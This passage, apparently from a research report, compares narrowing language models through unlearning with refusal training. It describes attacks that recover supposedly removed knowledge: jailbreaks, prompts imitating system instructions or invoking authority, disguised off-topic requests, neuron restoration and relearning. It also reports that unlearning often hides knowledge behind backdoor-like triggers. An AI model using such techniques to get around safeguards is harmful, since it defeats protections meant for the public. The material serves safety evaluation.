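Lynch and colleagues tried their list on a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Those researchers had fine-tuned it on text in which generic words replaced the books' own names and terms. They then had GPT-4 judge how much knowledge of the books the model showed when it continued Harry Potter passages. The narrowed model scored 77% lower than the original.

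On trivia questions, most of that difference disappeared. The narrowed model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse on two-choice questions. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score favored the training method, because a high score requires Harry Potter terms, which the training had taught the model to avoid. Still, the training lowered the familiarity score more than simply telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter.

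Translating the passages into Spanish and Russian lowered both models' scores, and the narrowed model still scored below the original. But Llama 2 was weak in both languages, so this was only limited evidence that the forgetting carried over to them. A fairer test would count only the translated questions that the original model can answer.

Two jailbreaks modestly raised the narrowed model's familiarity with the removed material. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that even a prompt with no trick in it, only filler text before the question, can bring back removed knowledge. Testers should also ask about related facts, because a supposedly forgotten fact may survive through others that imply it, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out. For example, a model that no longer gives a writer's birthplace might still name the river that ran past the writer's childhood home.

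In an open-book test, the tester puts documents in the prompt. Giving the Harry Potter model the first few lines of the first book, or a general summary, raised its familiarity with material that the prompt didn't contain, so some knowledge had survived. When the document contains the answer, as in O'Brien and colleagues' questions about biology abstracts, a correct response shows only that the model can read the document. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) therefore proposes that tests give the model as little new information as possible.

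### Forty questions about two invented authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a standard forgetting score can differ from what an attacker can extract from the model. The researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B Instruct about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tried to make it forget some of them with six methods. Microsoft Research also presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

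Two methods left the weights unchanged and altered the prompt, for instance by adding examples with wrong answers. The other four changed the weights: RMU, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers. TOFU's main score, Forget Quality, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model behaves on the forgotten questions like one that was never trained on those authors. With 20 authors to forget, the prompt methods scored 0.006 or less, so the researchers attacked only the other four.

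A second Llama model wrote attacks in eight styles for each of 40 questions about two authors, and rewrote the attacks that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it contained, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had Forget Quality scores between 0.919 and 0.999, and leaked in 72.8% to 75.3% of attacks. The model unlearned with RMU had a lower Forget Quality, 0.765, and leaked in 84.3%. Without unlearning, the model leaked in 87.5%.

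Prompts that invoked authority or imitated system instructions worked best, drawing out leaks in 82.5% to 90% of cases. Multiple-choice prompts worked worst, at 45% to 70%. But clever prompting explains little of the result, because the "direct" style, which did little more than request a full factual answer, drew out leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. The forgetting score, Forget Quality, is probably much of the problem. It is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between two models, and with 40 questions a high value may only mean that the test had too little data to detect a difference.

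The leak rates are less certain than they look. When a person checked ten responses, the automatic verdict was right on seven. It missed one real leak and counted two wrong answers as leaks. In one of those two, the SimNPO model's response gave the jobs of an author's parents as architect and journalist instead of florist and game developer, yet the judge scored it 0.739. The judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with word overlap between the response and the right answer, but this is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because a wrong answer that repeats the question's wording also overlaps with the right one. Some responses from a model that had never seen the authors would therefore be counted as leaks too. Gupta and colleagues don't report a leak rate for such a model, so it's unclear how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% is surviving knowledge.

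They also translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without adding attacks, and counted leaks in only 2.95% of 1,116 answers. They scored these answers by word overlap, which could miss a correct answer in another language. The leak rates were almost the same for all four methods in every language, and they report no rate for the original model. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that the facts were inaccessible in other languages.

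### Looking inside 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, audited public models that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). They had the models' weights, so they could run stronger tests. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it." 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the audit, gives the detailed figures.

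The audit asked WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions in two ways. In the usual format, the model picks a letter, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the same as guessing. In the other, the tester removes the letters and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. A common way to do this is to score an answer of *n* tokens by

(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*),

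where *p*(*t*) is the probability the model gives to token *t* after the question and the earlier part of the answer. Averaging keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

This is strong evidence of hiding, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge survived. Some WMDP answers are easy to guess from their length or style, and a model that had lost every fact could still pick them. Running the same test on a model that had never read about hacking would show how many answers a model can get right from such clues.

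Shone and Dunlap also investigated how the knowledge was hidden and found two mechanisms. In the first, which resembles a backdoor, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal calculations, much as RMU's junk does. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

The second mechanism blocks the answer near the output. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed in the last ones. These methods amplified the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times for the first three and by hundreds of times for TAR. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that unlearning causes some neurons to counteract the right answer.

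If unlearning only blocks an answer, undoing the block should bring the answer back. In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers found a direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a similar result from Łucki and colleagues, who edited an unlearned model's activations without changing its weights and raised its biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

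Restoring neurons has a weakness as a test because it copies part of the original model back in. Restoring enough of them would bring the knowledge back even if unlearning had erased it. A few dozen neurons are probably too few to do that. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of their 18 test facts.

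Probes can test for remaining knowledge without copying anything back into the model. In the Harry Potter model, they identified the right answers to easy questions as accurately as in the original model. *Suppression is not Deletion*, which applies a series of six tests to coding models, reports that probes could still distinguish outdated uses of software libraries from current ones after unlearning. But a probe may learn the distinction from the labelled examples used to train it, so the tester should also train the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge, for comparison.

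Tests of relearning most need a comparison with a model that never learned the material. Lynch and colleagues took a model that had been trained to forget Harry Potter and fine-tuned it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books. Its familiarity with the books rose nearly to the original model's level, but they had no model that was never trained on the books for comparison.

### Abilities that nobody listed

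All these tests require the tester to know what to look for. With passive narrowing, the set of abilities to be lost is open-ended, so a developer can test only a sample, preferably a random one.

Suppose the developer draws 300 tasks at random from a large collection unrelated to programming, and the narrowed model fails them all. If it could still do a share *p* of the collection, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives

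*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a narrowed model fails all 300 tasks drawn at random from a larger collection, the developer can be 95% confident that it can still do at most about 1% of the collection. A single success among the 300 would raise this bound to about 1.6%. When the model fails every task, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks without a success.

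The remaining 1% could include the worst abilities. If one task in 10,000 involves rescuing a failing virus culture, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing one. The bound also holds only for the collection the developer sampled from, and nobody has a list of everything a language model can do. A collection of requests to a general chatbot, for example, would include very little virology.

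Each known dangerous subject therefore needs its own sample of tasks. With 20 such subjects and 300 tasks in each, every bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 64%. About 600 tasks per subject would give 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold.

Elicitation matters just as much. If the tests bring out a surviving ability only with probability *s*, the chance of 300 failures becomes (1 − *sp*)^300, and the bound grows to about 1%/*s*, which is 2% when *s* is one half and 10% when *s* is one tenth. Shone and Dunlap's audit suggests that *s* can be low for ordinary questions. A developer could estimate *s* by hiding some known abilities in a copy of the model and counting how many the tests reveal.

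The choice of tasks can also weaken the bound. A task that the original model couldn't do gives no information about narrowing. If the original could do only 200 of the 300, the bound on the share of its old abilities that survive is 1.5%. Multiple-choice questions are worse because the model can guess. A model that scores exactly 25% on 300 four-option questions could still know the answers to 5% of them.

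A real coding assistant would not fail all 300 tasks. It would still do arithmetic and summarize a paragraph, and it might correct someone's French. Its developer should decide before the test which of these abilities the job requires, because afterward it would be too easy to excuse each success as necessary for programming.

### Losses that nobody wanted

Narrowing can also remove abilities that customers need, and the average score may barely change. Suppose 2% of a coding assistant's users write in Swahili, and the share of their requests it handles well falls from 70% to 20%. The average score drops by one percentage point. A developer who tests Swahili separately would still need about 350 tasks for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%. Giving both versions the same tasks and counting those that go from right to wrong usually requires fewer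 tasks.

One good test is to question the model on subjects close to the removed one. A model trained to forget Harry Potter showed no significant loss of general ability in its makers' tests, but Lynch and colleagues found that it had lost some knowledge of English mythology and of the production of the Harry Potter films.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes work by Dang and colleagues in which single words from the forget set acted as triggers that made answers to harmless questions worse. A coding model that has unlearned virology might similarly write poor code whenever a variable is named after a virus. General tests such as MMLU would miss this, but a developer could check for it by putting words from the forget set into the comments and variable names of ordinary programming tasks and seeing whether the scores fall.

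None of these tests catches the loss of an ability that matters only for a use the developer never thought of. A company that runs its own model could send a small share of real requests to both the old and new versions before switching, and have reviewers compare the answers. A developer who publishes weights can't do that, and will mostly hear about lost abilities from users.

### A minimal report

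A developer who sells a model as narrowed could publish a few pages covering the following.

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Models tested | The released version, any quantized version, and the original for comparison |
| Intended use | What the model should keep, what it should lose, and what falls in between |
| Removed subjects | Scores before and after narrowing, and the score from guessing, for letter choices, answer probabilities and free answers |
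| Attacks | Who attacked the model, with what access, for how long, and their best result |
| Relearning | The data, training steps and cost needed to restore the ability, and the same for a model that never had it |
| Unlisted abilities | Where the sampled tasks came from, how many each version could do, the upper bound, and the estimate of *s* |
| Unwanted losses | Results by language and kind of task, with the largest falls |

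The developer could show the successful prompts and the forget set to an outside tester but should otherwise keep them private, since both could help someone do harm.

Few developers could afford the comparison model in the relearning row. Those who instead use Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts should say that it doesn't measure how quickly the model would relearn the subject.

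## When is narrowing preferable to refusal training?

A company that doesn't want its coding assistant to help with virology can narrow the model, or it can train the model to refuse everything except programming. Refusal training is cheaper and keeps abilities the company may want later. Whether it is enough depends on how reliably the model keeps to programming and on who might try to make it do something else.

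### Training a model to stay on topic

Yunis and colleagues, at IBM Research, compared six ways to keep a model on topic. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was meant to solve arithmetic word problems and work out the results of described functions. It was also trained to refuse six kinds of request, such as summarizing an article or continuing a dialogue. The researchers then tested it on those six and on two new kinds, factual questions and everyday requests such as recipes.

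| Method | On-topic requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | New off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Every method included the standing instruction, which did little by itself. Fine-tuning on examples taught the model to refuse the kinds of request it had trained on, but it still answered about half of the requests of new kinds. Preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to each request, did somewhat better. Circuit breakers and the probe did best on new kinds of request, but the figures are rough because the tests included only two. In other tests, fine-tuning worked better when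 the examples of requests to refuse were more varied. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, so a company could collect the data cheaply.

Yunis and colleagues also tried seven attacks that changed only the user's text. In one, the user added a false instruction that made the off-topic task the model's job. In another, the user made the off-topic request after an ordinary on-topic exchange. The standing instruction and fine-tuning held up poorly. Circuit breakers and the probe held up best, but no method came close to stopping every attack. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activations only near the end of the prompt, which may explain why attackers could get around these two methods.

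None of these methods removes an ability. The probe doesn't change the model, and the others train small matrices on top of the original weights. Yunis and colleagues measured success by counting refusals, and they didn't test how quickly retraining would undo the refusals.

Larger models have the same weakness when they rely on instructions alone. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 20 open models 21 different jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, then asked unrelated exam questions. It also tested versions of the questions that another model had rewritten to look like part of the job. Qwen3 235B refused 99.3% of the original questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 69.7% and 4.2%. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 76.4% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have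 answered.

Their overall score is

2*AR*/(*A* + *R*),

where *A* is the percentage of on-topic questions the model accepts and *R* is the average of its two refusal rates. For Qwen3 235B, *A* is 99.05 and *R* is 64.01, which gives 77.8. That sounds respectable for a model that answered 71% of the disguised questions. Adding a prompt that directed the model back to its job description improved Llama 3.3's result by 41%. The questions were harmless, so these failures don't show that the models would also help with a weapon. They do show that instructions won't stop a user who makes a modest effort to disguise a request.

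*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a newer approach, a gate that learns only from on-topic data and rejects or reroutes everything else. Like passive narrowing, it needs only a whitelist. It could reject requests from some groups of users or on some topics more often than others, a risk the paper acknowledges.

### Five kinds of deployment

How much protection a refusal gives depends on what else the provider controls.

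| Deployment | Who can alter the weights | Can the provider monitor use? | Can it revoke access? | Can it list the intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, fixed weights | The provider | Yes | Yes | Yes for one product, hardly for a general assistant |
| Hosted, customers may fine-tune | The provider, and customers through its service | Yes, including the training data | Yes | The customer can do it better |
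| Downloadable weights | Anyone | No | No | Only roughly |
| Stolen weights | The thief | No | No | Yes, but the thief may have other uses in mind |
| Small model in a device | Anyone who extracts the weights | Only if the device reports back | Sometimes, through updates | Usually yes |

For a hosted model with fixed weights, refusals and classifiers should come first, because the provider can watch for attacks, improve its filters and close accounts. Attackers can only send prompts to such a model, which also makes narrowing harder to undo. In Che and colleagues' tests on unlearned models, prompt attacks recovered much less biology knowledge than tampering did. A method that suppresses an ability without removing it may therefore still be useful for a hosted model.

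Narrowing is more attractive when customers can fine-tune the model, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals. A customer who fine-tunes a model on company code may weaken its refusals by accident, but the code is unlikely to teach a narrowed model the virology it lost. The provider can also inspect the training data and limit the number of steps, so a defense that holds for only a few hundred steps could be adequate, though it would be nearly useless for a model whose weights are published.

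Refusals offer very little protection once a model's weights can be downloaded, so the developer must choose between removing the ability, accepting the risk and not publishing the weights. Because the developer can't foresee every use, active narrowing of a few dangerous subjects is the better fit. Filtering the pretraining data is preferable if it is still possible, since post-training methods have a poor record of withstanding retraining.

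Stolen weights give a thief the same freedom, but theft may never happen, and narrowing would limit honest customers every day in the meantime. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists security against weight theft among the protections for chemical and biological risks, alongside classifiers and access controls. A company could also keep its unrestricted model on a few well-guarded machines and run narrowed copies elsewhere. That would help only if the narrowing withstood retraining, because someone able to steal the weights can probably also fine-tune them.

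Passive narrowing best suits a small model in a device such as a car or kitchen appliance. Its maker can list what it should do, and often has to prune or distill it anyway to make it fit. Monitoring may be impossible when the device is offline, and other safeguards may work less well on small models. Yunis and colleagues found that their probe did poorly on a model with a billion parameters. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a set of safeguards for small language models mishandled 102 of the 600 cases in a stress test, letting some harmful requests through and blocking some legitimate ones. But a small model usually has less dangerous knowledge to remove, and an attacker who wants help with virology would do better to download a large one.

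### Hosted models with less hacking ability

Anthropic has tried to limit a dangerous ability in models that it runs itself. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement doesn't include the method or the size of the effect. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview but also less capable in general, so the difference doesn't show that the effort worked. Anthropic still used filters to block high-risk requests when it released the model, and it offered a program through which security professionals could apply for wider access.

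Anthropic avoided training two later models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 nevertheless became much better at these tasks as its general ability grew. In one test, a model tries to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The table gives results with the filters switched off.

| Model | Firefox trials with a full working attack | Open-source targets where it found a flaw | Targets it fully took over |
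|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 80% | 13 |

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5. Leaving out cyber training clearly didn't keep Opus 5's hacking ability low. It may have slowed the ability's growth, but nobody can tell by how much without a version of Opus 5 that had the training. Leaving out such training is also a much weaker measure than narrowing, because it doesn't remove anything the model learned elsewhere.

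A less dangerous model can have looser controls, though. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but doesn't allow its stronger model, Fable 5, to do so. It expects the filters to intervene about 85% less often with Opus 5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models at least as capable. Opus 5 has no such requirement for general access. Narrowing could therefore make up for some of the usefulness it removes if it let the provider block fewer honest requests and keep less data.

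Fable 5 gets a similar effect by routing some requests to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it launched with safeguards that sent certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. A provider could send such requests to a narrowed model instead. Routing leaves the stronger model intact for other work, but it protects only against requests that a classifier catches.

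### A worked decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to remove virology from a coding model. It can estimate the expected harm per year as

*N* × *p* × *q* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of serious attempts at misuse, *p* is the chance of getting past the safeguards, *q* is the chance that the ability is present or cheap to restore, and *D* is the average harm from a success. All the numbers in this example are invented.

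There are 1,000 attempts a year, and a success does $100,000 of harm on average, since most successes cause no harm. On the company's own machines, refusals and classifiers together let 1% of attempts through. The model knows virology, so *q* is 1, and the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × $100,000 = $1 million a year. Narrowing would lower *q* to 0.3 and so prevent $700,000 of harm. But it would also make the model slightly worse at programming and drive away some customers who write software for biologists, which would cost the company $2 million a year. This is more than the harm prevented, so the company should keep the ability and rely on refusals.

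(One percent would be very low for refusals alone. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, without its additional safeguards, refused 81.0% of a set of harmful coding requests.)

Suppose the company publishes the weights. The classifiers are gone and refusals are easy to remove, so *p* rises to 0.9. Narrowing now lowers *q* only to 0.7, because many attackers can retrain the model. Each total in the table is the expected harm plus the lost usefulness, in millions of dollars, assuming that refusals are free and that without them every attempt gets through.

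| Choice | Hosted | Public weights | Public weights, with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 1.0 | 90.0 | 99.5 |
| Narrowing only | 32.0 | 72.0 | 100.5 |
| Both | 2.3 | 65.0 | 100.2 |

With public weights, narrowing alone now beats refusals alone, and using both is best. But this holds only if the narrowing is at least slightly durable. If retraining is so cheap that *q* falls only to 0.98, using both costs $90.2 million, and the company would do better with refusals alone. To be worth its cost, narrowing has to stop at least one in 45 of the attackers who get past the refusals.

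Narrowing can also be preferable for the hosted model if the harm is severe enough. It prevents seven successes a year, so it pays for itself if the average success does more than about $286,000 of harm. A small chance of a pandemic could easily raise the average above that. A company might therefore narrow a hosted model for virology but rely on refusals for less serious dangers.

In the formula, *p* and *q* are not independent. People skilled enough to defeat a refusal are probably also better at restoring an ability, so *q* should be estimated for them, not for the average attacker. If the model is hosted, the company could collect the jailbreaks that worked on the original and count how many get correct virology out of the narrowed version.

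### When the same ability is available elsewhere

The last column of the table covers the case where an equally able, unrestricted model is free to download, and 95% of the attackers who fail with the company's model succeed with that one. Narrowing then prevents only 5% of the harm it would otherwise have prevented, or $1.35 million, which is less than the $2 million it costs. Refusals alone are again preferable, though they also prevent little harm in this case.

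Moonshot, for example, cut the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Constantin reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored higher than the released version. For an attacker who could download either model, the cuts lowered the best available score by only 4.8 percentage points, about half of the reduction in Kimi's own score.

Narrowing a model achieves little if a substitute is available, but the substitute has to be equally good at the particular misuse and equally easy to find and run. A model that matches another on general tests may still be worse at virology. If two companies publish equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that narrowing its own would achieve little, although narrowing both might prevent a great deal of harm. Meta's case for releasing Code World Model has this weakness, because it was that comparable open models did as well or better on tests of dangerous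 abilities.

### Objections from both sides

People who favor removal object that refusals and filters leave the dangerous ability in the model. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections on Fable 5 are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because attackers with time and money will keep looking for another way in. Slowing attackers down is still useful for a hosted model, because it gives the provider time to notice them, and each failed attempt can expose an account or a technique. Providers lose this advantage when the weights are public, because attackers can practice unseen. But much of what developers call removal also only slows attackers down, since a little retraining undoes it.

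Developers should use narrowing to remove dangerous subjects that are far from a model's intended use, and control the ones close to it by other means. People who favor refusals object that narrowing takes abilities away from honest users and still fails to protect where it matters most. This objection is strong for hacking, an obvious danger in a coding model, because Opus 5 became good at it without any training on cyber tasks, and removing the underlying programming skill would ruin the product. The objection is weak for virology, since programming doesn't depend on it.

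### Using both

As a second layer behind refusal training, narrowing is most useful when the two fail in different circumstances. If a jailbreak gets past a refusal, the model should then lack the knowledge to answer. A narrowed model still needs refusals so that users who ask an off-topic question know to look elsewhere. Without them, it may respond with nonsense or a confident mistake. When Yunis and colleagues asked a model trained with circuit breakers to write a letter to its younger self, it produced little but the words "words" and "TV".

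The two layers can also interfere with each other. In the test on arithmetic and described functions, a model trained with fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers refused 26% of on-topic requests, more than with either method alone. Pruning and the recovery training that follows it can weaken refusals. A developer should therefore narrow the model, then repair its refusals, then test both the narrowing and the refusals again. These tests should include a relearning attack, because the repair may have revived some of the lost ability. If the provider uses probes, it should retrain them on the narrowed model's activations and check that they still catch harmful requests.
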